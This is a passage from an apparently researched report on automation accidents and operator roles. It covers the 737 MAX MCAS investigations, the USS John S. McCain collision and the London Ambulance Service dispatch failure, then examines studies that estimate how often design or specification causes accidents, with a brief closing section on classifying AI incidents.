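Nobody seriously disputes that MCAS was badly designed, but investigators disagree about how much other factors contributed. KNKT named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash without ranking them. A Florida repair shop had probably miscalibrated the replacement sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer who fitted it did not record the test values that would have shown whether it was working. The captain of the previous flight reported some of the alerts but neither the stick shaker nor his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew had no warning of either. That crew's first officer had struggled with checklists and aircraft handling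 in training, and the two pilots communicated poorly.

The Ethiopian investigators, by contrast, gave MCAS as the only probable cause in their final report of December 2022, according to Flightradar24. They left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, agreed with the NTSB that the report did not sufficiently cover the crew's performance (AIN, *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report*, 2023). Some people involved in the investigation concluded that pilot performance had played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

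Neither side was entirely detached. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. The BEA's agreement strengthens the criticism, since its staff had read out the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request. The critics are also right that leaving out the crew weakens the investigation. The crew had found the right switches but apparently turned them back on. Why they did so is a human factors question, and the answer could improve both training and design.

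The pilots have prominent defenders. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that three of the four had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. It also quoted Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, as arguing that manufacturers should first build aircraft without "inadvertent traps" for pilots.

The crews' mistakes matter less in judging Boeing's assumption than this dispute suggests. The regulations require that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill, so a safety assessment has to allow for a first officer who is slow with checklists. It also has to allow for bad repairs, which are one of many reasons sensors fail. None of the three crews that faced the fault, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are a small sample, and better-trained crews might have saved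 both aircraft. But Boeing's rating depended on nearly every crew coping, and the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

Boeing therefore specified the pilots' role in an MCAS failure wrongly, and then withheld the specification from the pilots. The safety assessment required them to respond within a few seconds, but their manual did not mention MCAS.

### What the rules now require

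In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure if they had assumed pilots would respond to it promptly and correctly. The request covered the MAX and every other US-certified airliner, because Boeing had followed standard guidance and other companies had probably made similar assumptions. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for validating such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also called for the standards for pilot response times to be re-examined.

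In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directs the FAA to require a safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must use realistic pilot response times and consider effects on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment and update it if the design changes again. If these requirements had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to reassess the pilots' response when it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and show the FAA its reasoning.

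The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews decide what to deal with first. Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting approval. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

The FAA's revised rule on system safety took effect in September 2024. It makes the ban on catastrophic single failures part of the regulation and requires aircraft systems to inform pilots of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. It does not set a response time or specify how to measure one, so manufacturers must still justify their own figures to the regulator. Because such rules generally apply to new applications, most airliners flying in 2026 still rely on safety assessments made under the older guidance.

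## What happens when the organisation around the operator is left out?

Uber and Boeing misjudged what one or two people at the controls could do. An operator on a warship's bridge or in an ambulance control room also depends on colleagues, instructors, written procedures and whoever sets the working hours. The US Navy and the London Ambulance Service automated part of their operators' work but left many of these arrangements unsettled.

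### How the McCain's steering moved to the next console

At about 5.24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The destroyer's crew believed that their steering had failed, but it had not, according to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*.

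A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional controls with touch screens as part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. The helmsman could steer and set the speed of both propeller shafts from one screen. He could also pass either job to another station, such as the lee helm beside him or aft steering near the stern.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, control of steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without another's agreement. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, explain that this was deliberate, so that sailors elsewhere could take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had put the ship in backup manual mode that morning.

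At 5.19 he saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and he ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm. Steering moved there too. The rudder returned to the centre, and the ship began to drift left because the helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. The helmsman's wheel no longer did anything, so he called out a loss of steering. The sailor next to him, at the lee helm, had control of the steering but didn't know it. Each screen showed which station was in control, but in a small box of green text not much bigger than ordinary print. Investigators never established who had moved the steering. The NTSB thought someone had probably used the lee helm console to take it, but all three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have moved it.

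A second mistake made the drifting ship turn sharply. The crew had to transfer the two shafts one at a time, which uncoupled their throttles. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left propeller. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the right one kept turning at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds. Displays on the bridge showed the difference, but nobody noticed it while they were all looking for a steering fault.

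The crew could still have returned steering to the helm by pressing a red emergency button there, and the NTSB concluded that doing so promptly would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch told him to skip pressing it, because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. Sailors at the stern finally pressed their own button and took control. Somebody on the bridge, who also misunderstood what the emergency button did, then pressed the one there and took control back. The stern regained control 31 seconds before impact.

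### Training and procedures on the McCain

The Navy had bought the system partly to save labour, and told Congress that needing fewer people on watch was a key benefit. Miller and colleagues report that a destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more people, and that the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship.

That saving depended on people who were not on the bridge, including instructors and maintenance staff. The Navy required a specially trained technician aboard to maintain the system, but waived the requirement for the McCain because it was short of staff. The ship's second in command told investigators that few of its technicians understood the system and that they usually dealt with faults by rebooting it. Jeffery Butler, the chief petty officer who had to train the crew, had received at most an hour of instruction himself.

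Two of the three sailors at the consoles were on loan from a cruiser, the Antietam, which had different steering controls. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports, that the captain signed one man's qualification on the day he came aboard. The third sailor, the helmsman, had joined the Navy six months earlier. All three were qualified on paper, but the ship's standard did not require anyone to demonstrate that they could transfer control between stations.

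The crew could not have carried out the captain's order by following the documents either, however competent they were. The NTSB found that the ship's written procedures did not explain how to shift steering from one bridge station to another. The Navy's operating instructions had no steps for transferring engine control or recoupling the throttles, and no warning that some actions uncoupled them automatically.

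Some of the faults lay aboard the ship. The written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal one, but Sanchez used backup mode instead. Miller and colleagues attribute this to months of false alarms, which had destroyed his trust in the automation. In The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), however, he did not mention the alarms and said that backup mode gave a more direct link to the steering. Captains of other ships told him they preferred it too. Whatever their reasons, the practice was so common that the Navy should have recognised that its guidance did not suit the people using it.

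Sanchez also rejected his officers' advice to bring extra crew to the bridge before entering the strait, because he wanted them to have another hour's sleep. He was choosing between too few crew on the bridge and too little sleep, though his decision looks reckless in hindsight. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24, and the Navy had no standard for how much they needed.

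The Navy and the NTSB emphasised different causes of the John S McCain collision. In October 2017, the Navy listed three causes: the crew's loss of situational awareness, their failure to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and their poor knowledge of the steering and propulsion controls. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It treats the crew's mistakes and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. The board also found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely.

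The NTSB's account is more convincing because it explains why the crew knew so little. It is also supported by the Navy's later acknowledgement that dozens of other destroyers also lacked clear instructions for transferring control. Those destroyers had not collided with anything, so the lack of clear instructions did not by itself make an accident inevitable. The investigations also do not establish exactly what the Navy decided when it first ordered the system in 2008. The best evidence is the Navy's later review of the accidents, in which it criticised designers for adding automation to save money "without considering the effect to operators" who were used to the older equipment.

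### What the Navy changed

The Navy first changed the instructions, warning every destroyer captain that control could move between stations by accident. It told them to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system. Sanchez had been trying to set up this arrangement when he lost control of the ship. A year later, the Navy required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. By then, Sanchez and Butler had pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Butler's offence was partly that he didn't understand the system, on which the Navy had given him very little training.

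The NTSB made seven recommendations. Among other things, it asked the Navy to keep ships in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, write the missing procedures, require sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer control, and adopt the rest standards that apply to merchant crews. It also asked the Navy to follow an established standard for human factors in ship design when modernising its controls.

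The most visible change was the return of physical throttles, which the Navy decided on after a survey in which crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). At the time, it planned to refit 32 destroyers over seven years and to install the new controls on ships under construction. Task & Purpose notes that physical throttles make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, which is what the McCain's crew missed. Borrowed sailors still need to learn how to hand over the steering, so the certification matters at least as much.

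### A dispatch system for London

The London Ambulance Service had a harder problem than the Navy because its new system changed the work of hundreds of people at once. The service received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day and, until January 1992, handled them entirely on paper. A control assistant wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a collection point, where a colleague passed it to one of three allocators, each covering a part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance, and someone else telephoned its station or radioed its crew.

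Managers wanted to automate nearly all of this. The call taker would type in the details, and the computer would propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker would dispatch it by sending the details to a terminal in the vehicle. Human allocators would handle only the difficult cases. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the main source for what followed, notes that no other emergency service in Britain had attempted so much.

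A small team wrote the specification between autumn 1990 and February 1991. A contract analyst did most of the work, helped by the service's systems manager, a former ambulance man with no professional background in computing. The team also included the control room manager and people representing training and communications, but the ambulance crews were almost entirely absent. Managers had invited the crews' unions, but relations were poor after a national pay dispute. The unions were reluctant to take part at first, and the team went ahead without them.

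The planners did consider the people who would use the system. They wrote a companion paper setting out new working methods for the control room and the crews, but hardly discussed it with the crews. The specification was detailed and left suppliers little room to suggest alternatives. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had formally approved it.

The design rested on several assumptions about people and equipment:

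- The computer would always know where each ambulance was and whether it was free.
- Crews would press the right buttons on their terminals, in the right order, at every stage of a job.
- They would take the vehicle that the computer had chosen.
- The radio network could carry the extra messages.
- Staff would trust the computer's choices and not try to second-guess them.

None of these was safe. Vehicles passed through radio blackspots, and crews attending to a patient sometimes forgot the buttons. Nobody had calculated how much traffic the radio network would have to carry, although some unsuccessful bidders had questioned its capacity. In a memo, a manager proposed reviewing the network after the full system had started running.

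The assumption about vehicles was meant to change working practice. Ambulance stations were used to deciding for themselves which crew and vehicle to send. Managers thought this outdated and expected the computer to end it. The inquiry called them "misguided or naive" for believing that a computer system could do so by itself. Crews went on swapping vehicles, and each swap produced an error message that someone in the control room had to clear by hand.

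The service also set a tight deadline of 8 January 1992, 11 months after completing the specification, and told bidders that it was not negotiable. Its own consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package. The project still missed the deadline, and the delay undid much of the training because staff forgot some of what they had learned and the software kept changing. The service trained control room staff and ambulance crews separately, so neither group understood how much the other depended on it.

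### How small errors brought it down

For most of 1992 the service used parts of the system alongside paper, with human allocators still choosing the ambulances. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, it put the whole system into operation. Managers removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside, and stopped dividing London into three areas. The system still had 81 known faults, including two severe enough, on the service's own scale, to make it unfit for use.

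The trouble began with errors that had been manageable before. If a crew finished a job and its message did not get through, the computer kept treating the ambulance as busy and sent another from further away. The patient waited longer, and somebody rang again to ask where the ambulance was. A call taker had to answer, which delayed the next emergency call, and the computer sometimes treated the repeat call as a new incident.

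Inside the control room, missing and inconsistent reports produced error messages faster than staff could clear them. Uncleared messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the computer. Older items scrolled off the top of the screen, and staff forgot them. At one point staff deleted the queue to speed up the computer, which probably left some patients with no ambulance on the way. Crews who had been sent too far, or to a patient another crew had already reached, became frustrated and may have reported their status less carefully, leaving the computer with even less reliable information about where they were.

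Allocators had previously caught such errors by talking to the radio operator next to them. Now they sat apart, and the service had told everyone to keep voice messages to a minimum. The average wait for a call to be answered reached about ten minutes. The service carried fewer patients that day than its daily average for October, although managers blamed an unusually busy day. Much of the extra call volume came from people ringing back.

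Managers also accused crews of sabotaging the system. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought that deliberate misreporting had probably done no more harm than transmission faults. It also doubted that software in that condition would have worked even with good labour relations. When the inquiry reported, no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although newspapers had claimed that patients died as a result of delays.

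The following days provide some of the best evidence of what the organisation contributed. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to taking calls by computer and having people choose the ambulances. It added call takers, again let stations decide which crew to send, and allowed crews to sort out misunderstandings by radio. With the same computers and largely the same software, the service ran reasonably well for a week. This shows that people could cope with the system's errors if they had enough colleagues and the freedom to correct them. However, the service had also stopped using automatic allocation, the least reliable part of the software, so the organisational changes can't be given all the credit for the improvement.

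On 4 November the computer itself crashed. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, until none was left. The backup computer did not take over because nobody had set it up for the printer-based arrangement the service was then using. Better staffing would not have prevented that. The control room went back to paper, with little disruption because it was two in the morning.

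### What the replacement can show

The service later replaced the system with one it developed with staff involvement, as the inquiry had urged. The inquiry had also recommended a much slower programme, lasting up to four years. It proposed starting with computerised call taking and printed forms, then giving human allocators reliable information about vehicles, and only then letting the computer suggest which one to send. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only once everyone had complete confidence in those suggestions. This reversed the order of 1992, when the service had made everything depend on the most difficult function.

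A successful replacement would show that London's size and traffic did not rule out computerised dispatch, but not how much of the success came from consulting staff, because too much else changed. The inquiry also called for a professional project manager, a new head of IT, thorough testing and better management training. Other pressures continued, including a further review that the health secretary received in January 1995, prompted by delays in sending an ambulance to Nasima Begum the previous June (Hansard, 1995). The review found progress since 1993, but also listed many improvements still needed in the service's management, working practices and performance.

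If the crews had been consulted earlier, the designers would at least have learned that people swapped vehicles and forgot to press buttons, which any crew member could have told them. The crews might still not have agreed to change, given how badly they and their managers got on.

### What each scope should have contained

Both organisations needed to settle the following points before they settled the design:

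| | USS John S. McCain | London dispatch system |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | How many people the bridge needs in crowded waters, how much rest they must have had, and a trained technician on board | Enough call takers and error-clearing staff for a bad day, and a full-time network manager |
| Training | A practical test in transferring steering and speed control, for sailors on loan as well | Joint training for crews and control room staff, close to the starting date and repeated after major changes |
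| Authority | Who may select backup manual mode, and who may reassign the controls near other ships | When allocators and stations may overrule the computer, and who may order a return to paper |
| Procedure | Steps for transferring control, recoupling the throttles and recovering steering | What to do about a swapped vehicle or a missing report, and a tested fallback |

The project teams could have foreseen the most important items on this list, although nobody could have foreseen them all and such lists are easy to draw up after an accident. The Navy had bought a system whose selling points included controlling the ship from several stations, so somebody could have asked how sailors would pass control between them. Answering the staffing and training questions would also have reduced the promised savings, perhaps enough to change the decision. In London, joint training and a gradual introduction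 would not have fitted into 11 months, and writing them into the scope would have shown, before the service signed a contract, that the deadline was impossible. The managers there already knew that crews swapped vehicles, and they wanted the system partly to stop it.

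## How often do investigations find the cause in design or specification?

The accidents described so far are well known because they were serious and closely investigated, so they can't show how common such failures are. Writers who want a rate usually turn to studies that sort many accidents by cause. In the most quoted of these studies, the share of accidents involving specification or design ranges from 44 to 79 per cent. These figures don't show how many accidents poor scoping causes, because the researchers counted different things and none of them counted poorly specified operator roles.

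### HSE's 44 per cent

In control engineering, the usual source is *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024), it remains one of the most cited publications on functional safety, which covers systems that must work correctly to prevent harm.

HSE looked at 34 incidents in which a control system had failed. It described 12 in detail, including crushings, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarised the other 22. It gave each incident one primary cause and assigned that cause to a phase in the system's life. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage of incidents for each phase, from which the number can be calculated.

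| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The famous figure therefore represents 15 of HSE's 34 cases. Even if HSE had drawn those cases at random from all control system failures, the true share could plausibly lie between about 29 and 61 per cent. The sample was probably not random, because HSE says the booklet's main purpose is to raise awareness, through case studies, of obvious defects that could have been prevented. Such cases are useful for teaching, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

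The data are also old. According to HSE's page for the booklet, the analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995, so every incident in it happened more than 30 years ago. *Learning from incidents* (2002) describes an HSE programme that was meant to improve incident data and lead to a successor to the booklet, but the second edition came out a year later with the original 34 cases. HSE maintains that the lessons still apply, which is easier to believe of the advice to work out what a system must do before building it than of the percentages.

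According to an IPESearch article on the design of safety systems, the "specification" category covers what a safety function has to do and how reliably it has to do it. The imaginary pump station's specification could fail by setting the wrong shutdown pressure, leaving out a valve, or relying on the operator to spot a leak that nobody could see from 80 kilometres away. HSE's five phases do not separate the last kind of failure from the other two, so the operator's role might account for most of the 15 incidents or for none.

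The same IPESearch article describes the 44 per cent as cases where someone specified incorrect equipment, which changes the lesson. A company that reads the figure this way will choose its sensors and valves more carefully, but it first needs to establish what they have to achieve. The article also adds the 15 per cent for design and implementation, and concludes that 59 per cent of the root causes are already in place when a plant starts up.

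### What other researchers counted as a design failure

Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), in *The contribution of design to accidents*, found a root cause in design in 51 per cent of their aviation cases and 46 per cent of their nuclear cases. When an investigation report did not name a root cause, they decided what it was, so the percentages partly reflect their judgement. This was hard to avoid because the reports were written for different purposes.

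For *Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, Moura, Beer and colleagues read the reports on 238 major accidents, most of them at refineries, chemical plants, offshore installations and nuclear sites. They recorded whether each of 53 factors was present, so they did not have to choose a single cause for each accident. Design failure was the most common factor, present in 66 per cent of the accidents, ahead of inadequate quality control and inadequate task allocation at about 60 per cent each.

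One of their examples shows how many factors a single "yes" for design failure can cover. At an American refinery, a worker had to isolate a pump before a repair. He turned the wrench on a valve until the wrench stood across the pipe, which normally means the valve is closed. But the wrench fitted onto a square collar that someone had installed the wrong way round, so the valve was open. An indicator on the valve correctly showed that it was open, but the worker disregarded it. A second man checked the position of the wrench and locked the valve open. The release and explosions that followed injured six people and stopped production for about six months.

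Moura and colleagues recorded ten factors for this accident. Six concerned what the men did and how they reasoned, and the others were ambiguous information, poor maintenance, poor quality control and a collar whose design allowed the wrong fitting. The accident counts towards the 66 per cent for design because design was one of the ten factors, so that figure doesn't show how often design was the main cause or how much it contributed. All the factors belonged to just one of the researchers' three groups (people, technology and organisation) in only 29 of the 238 accidents. Their scheme places design failure under organisation, where many engineers would not expect to find it.

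The highest figure, 79 per cent, comes from Kidam and Hurme's *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (2012). They studied 284 accidents involving pipes, tanks, reactors and other major equipment, and found at least one design error in 224 of them. Their definition of a design error was broad, covering any case where the accident report recommended a change to the process or its accompanying operating procedures. If a storage tank burned and the investigators recommended filling the space above the liquid with nitrogen in future, the original design would count as an error, even if the designers had good reason to omit the nitrogen.

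Kidam and Hurme say they take a design-oriented point of view. They note that some companies used to record bad weather as the root cause of an accident, while they themselves would blame a designer who had not allowed for the worst conditions. They suggest that their result is higher than earlier ones because they analysed the cases in more detail and selected accidents in which design was likely to matter.

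Kidam and Hurme's comparison with earlier work explains much of the spread. Design was the primary cause in 50 to 60 per cent of accidents and a main or lesser cause in 70 to 80 per cent, but it made up only about 25 per cent of all the contributing causes that investigators listed. All three figures can be correct, so a percentage for "design" means little unless the writer says what it is a percentage of. Their table comparing the studies lists HSE's result as 59 per cent for design error, which matches the sum of HSE's figures for specification and for design and implementation.

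### When designers made the errors

Scoping takes place early in a project, so the timing of design errors matters as well as their number. Kidam and Hurme found 526 errors and estimated when each one arose:

| Stage of the project | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 26 | 5% |
| Preliminary engineering | 116 | 22% |
| Basic engineering | 170 | 32% |
| Detailed engineering | 166 | 32% |
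| Construction and start-up | 26 | 5% |
| Changes during operation | 22 | 4% |

The first two stages are closest to the concept stage and together account for 27 per cent of the errors. Nearly all of those errors were about chemistry. Designers had overlooked how substances might react with one another or with impurities, or had chosen unsuitable temperatures and concentrations.

The dates are less certain than they look in the table. Kidam and Hurme mostly inferred them from the type of error and the equipment involved, and assigned each error to the stage at which engineers normally make the final decision. A bad idea from the first month of a project that was confirmed a year later therefore counts as a later error, so the early stages may be responsible for more than 27 per cent. An earlier researcher, Haastrup, attributed far more errors to detailed design and none to research. Kidam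 and Hurme think this may reflect a difference in viewpoint. If a reaction runs out of control, one analyst may blame the reactor's specification, while another blames the chemists who did not study the reaction properly years before.

### How close the figures come to the operator's role

Moura and colleagues found inadequate task allocation in 143 of their 238 accidents, but that count may include more than scoping failures. A designer who gave one operator too much to watch would have failed at scoping, but the label could also apply to a manager who scheduled two incompatible jobs for the same afternoon or a supervisor who sent the wrong person.

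Other results from the same dataset suggest that overloaded operators do not explain most of the 143. Excessive demands on staff appeared in only 13 accidents, irregular working hours in nine and inadequate support from the team in eight. Investigators may well have overlooked these problems, particularly in older reports. Still, if the problems with task allocation were mainly impossible jobs, excessive demands would probably appear more than 13 times. Gaps in training were much more common, with insufficient skills or knowledge in 54 per cent of the accidents. Like other findings of poor training, that figure does not show whether the scoping was at fault.

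Kidam and Hurme's study can't fill the gap because it excluded corrective actions that dealt with human and organisational failures. An accident that led only to a larger night shift would not have counted. Among the errors it did include, operating manuals account for 1 per cent and automation and instruments for 3 per cent. Operators' instructions may have mattered more than this suggests, since 41 per cent of the changes were to things other than hardware, including settings, manuals and emergency plans. In an earlier study of chemical accidents, the same researchers found that 23 per cent of the contributing causes lay in the interface between operators and equipment. In such cases, as with the refinery valve, the equipment has no technical fault, but its layout or display misleads the person using it. This category is closer to the operator's role, though it covers only the information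 operators receive, not their time, authority or training.

Johnsen and Winge cite two narrower studies from the North Sea. Lootz and colleagues linked 30 to 40 per cent of the oil and gas leaks on Norwegian offshore installations from 2002 to 2009 to unfortunate design features, and thought a different design could have prevented them. Sandhåland and colleagues examined 23 accidents involving supply ships and found poor situational awareness among the causes of 13. In those 13, the crew had failed to perceive something important. Johnsen and Winge assume this was because of poor interfaces or insufficient training, which have different remedies.

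None of these figures measures the rate of missing or mistaken operator roles. Such failures could be rarer than design failures in general, since they are only one kind. They could also be more common than the design counts imply, because researchers who count equipment faults may exclude staffing and authority.

### How "about half" became "50 to 80 per cent"

Several recent papers on automation repeat a single percentage for poor design. The number and its meaning both change from one to the next:

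| Source | Claim | Cited support |
|---|---|---|
| Johnsen and Winge, 2023 | Poor design is a root cause in about 50% of cases | Kinnersley and Roelen; Moura and colleagues |
| Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024 | Poor design that harms situational awareness is a root cause of 50–80% of accidents | Johnsen and colleagues (2023); Vatn and colleagues (2023) |
| Johnsen and Park, 2025 | Poor design causes 40–50% of accidents | Kinnersley and Roelen; Moura and colleagues |
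| Ocean Autonomy | Weaknesses in design, procedures or technology may be linked to 40–50% of adverse events | Research that its authors mention |

The first version is a fair summary of Kinnersley and Roelen. It is less faithful to Moura and colleagues, who counted contributing factors and reported 66 per cent, which Johnsen and Winge give as around 60. In their conclusion, Johnsen and Winge are more careful, referring to a root cause "or contributing cause", and they call for more data on the role of design.

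Little evidence supports the range of 50 to 80 per cent. Johnsen and Winge's review supports the lower end. The other paper cited, *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023), reports interviews with 14 experts about the difficulties of designing automated systems. The interviews help explain why projects neglect users, but the paper gives no percentage of accidents. Neither paper isolates accidents in which poor design harmed situational awareness. The closest evidence is the 13 supply ship accidents, which make up 57 per cent of a very small sample.

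Johnsen and Park's range of 40 to 50 per cent is too low for the studies they cite, which found 46, 51 and 66 per cent. A range of 40 to 60 per cent would better fit the counts of primary or root causes, which run from HSE's 44 per cent for specification alone to 59 per cent with design included. It would still leave out the counts of contributing factors, which are higher. Johnsen and Park also mention 80 per cent, but they describe it as an assumption one of them made to start a discussion with the design writer Don Norman. Ocean Autonomy's version is even less precise, because "adverse events" need not be accidents and "technology" could include a worn-out bearing.

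These estimates are not independent, because Stig Ole Johnsen, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is an author of all three papers in the table and of the interview study, and Ocean Autonomy's article quotes him. A separate figure may have added to the confusion. *Are Cognitive and organizational human factors missing from the blunt end* (Johnsen, 2014) reports that human factors have often been identified as root causes in 40 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry, and *Missing focus on human factors* (2018) repeats the range. Human factors here include workplace layout, workload and how a company organises its work, so the range is not an estimate for poor design either.

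Like Johnsen, Kidam and Hurme cite such figures loosely. Their paper begins by claiming that design errors cause 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, and credits Kinnersley and Roelen, among others, for the figure. Johnsen and Park reject the common claim that human error causes 80 per cent of shipping accidents, citing a 2021 paper by Wróbel that found no scientific basis for it. The same scepticism should apply to figures for accidents caused by design.

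### Can anyone count causes reliably?

Even with better citation, the counts themselves would be in doubt. In 2009, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight manuals for accident investigators and used the phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" to describe how an investigation's model of accidents steers its conclusions. Investigators will look for design problems if their method has a heading for design, but not if it stops at the operator's mistake.

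The method investigators use can affect how often they find causes in design. In *A Guide for Identifying Human Factors in Accident Investigations*, written for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Winge, Kilskar and Johnsen (2023) tell investigators to treat people's actions as consequences rather than causes. They list 82 factors that may have shaped those actions, including the interface, the organisation and the working environment. If the regulator follows this advice, its reports will probably mention design and organisation more often, even if the accidents do not change. Winge and colleagues also note that critics have found poor agreement between people who use HFACS, a widely used scheme for classifying human factors in accidents.

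Investigations can also be biased against finding design failures. Johnsen and Park complain that many investigations end once they have found a human error, and Johnsen and Winge point out that a popular accident model does not cover the design phase. If so, the older reports that most of these studies rely on have missed design failures, and the true share is higher. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which bias is stronger.

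Hindsight is also a problem, because readers of an accident report know which of the designers' decisions turned out badly. Kidam and Hurme's definition makes this worse by treating a recommendation written after the accident as proof of an earlier error. But the definition is easy to apply consistently, because two readers can usually agree on whether a report recommended a change, even if they disagree about whether a designer was at fault. A stricter test would be whether the designers knew about the danger at the time or could easily have found out. The people who fitted a square collar to a refinery valve might pass this test, but Boeing's designers would not, because one of the company's test pilots had shown in a simulator how dangerous a slow response could be.

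The most serious weakness is that all these researchers studied only systems that failed. To tell whether poor specification makes failure more likely, they would also need to know how many badly specified systems run for decades without an accident. If a share *a* of the failed systems and a share *b* of all systems are badly specified, then badly specified systems fail [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)] times as often as the others. If *a* is 44 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, badly specified systems fail about three times as often as the rest. If *b* is also 44 per cent, both groups fail equally often, and if *b* is 70 per cent, the badly specified systems fail only about a third as often. None of the studies provides a value for *b*.

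The share of investigations that find the cause in design or specification could be high, since Norway's regulator criticised the alarm systems at 53 of the 54 installations it reviewed. An investigator sent to any of those 53 after an accident could have reported a poor alarm system, whether or not it had contributed to the accident.

A good investigator traces how a flaw led to an accident and asks whether the accident would have happened without it. At the refinery, the misaligned collar explains why two trained men believed that an open valve was closed, and no comparison with other refineries is needed to see that. This reasoning is convincing for a single accident, but it does not show how often the same flaw does no harm elsewhere. A company would need to know that to work out how many accidents better scoping might prevent.

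Moura and colleagues report that design failures accompanied 73 per cent of operators' errors and were present in 66 per cent of all the accidents they studied. These figures imply that design failures were present in roughly 57 per cent of accidents without such errors. The difference of about 16 percentage points fits the idea that bad design leads people into mistakes. The researchers call the relationship close, but it is weaker than the 73 per cent suggests on its own. They also judged both whether each accident involved a design failure and whether it involved an operator's error, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

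Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause, because the "root" is often just the point at which the investigator stopped asking why. The refinery accident can be traced back further than the collar. The valve originally had a gear-operated mechanism, and when the refinery replaced it with a wrench, nobody dealt with the resulting mismatch between wrench and indicator. The pumps had also needed 23 earlier repairs for similar seal faults. Moura and colleagues recorded a design failure, but an investigator using HSE's scheme, which allows one primary cause, could equally have placed the accident under changes after commissioning or under maintenance. "Poor design" can be a shallow explanation, just as critics say "human error" is, since designers also work to deadlines and budgets that others set.

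HSE's question of when in a system's life someone could best have prevented a failure is still useful, even if accidents have no single root cause. Quite different methods also support the findings that single causes are rare and that design contributes to a large share of major industrial accidents. But the counts can't support a precise figure, or any figure for operator roles.

### Coding AI incidents

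People who classify failures of AI systems face the same choices. Johnsen and Park worry that "AI error" could become as convenient an explanation as human error has been. They recommend exploring classifications such as one that Cummings discussed in 2024, which builds on James Reason's work on organisational accidents. The problems they take from Cummings direct attention to the people who built or maintained the system. They include careless training of neural networks, poor testing, and model drift, in which a model performs worse as conditions move away from its training data and nobody corrects it.

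To count missing operator roles, coders would also have to record whether anyone had decided who would supervise the system, whether that person had the time, information and authority to step in, and whether the company kept to its plan. Press reports seldom contain such details. From the first reports of a crash like the one in Tempe, coders might be able to record a software fault or a distracted driver. Establishing how poorly Uber had overseen its operators took a full investigation with access to the company's procedures and managers.

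## How should work be divided between people and machines?

Function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, largely determines the operator's role. Nuclear regulators require it. Human factors specialists have developed methods for it since 1951 but still disagree about whether to start by comparing people with machines.

### Allocating functions on a ferry

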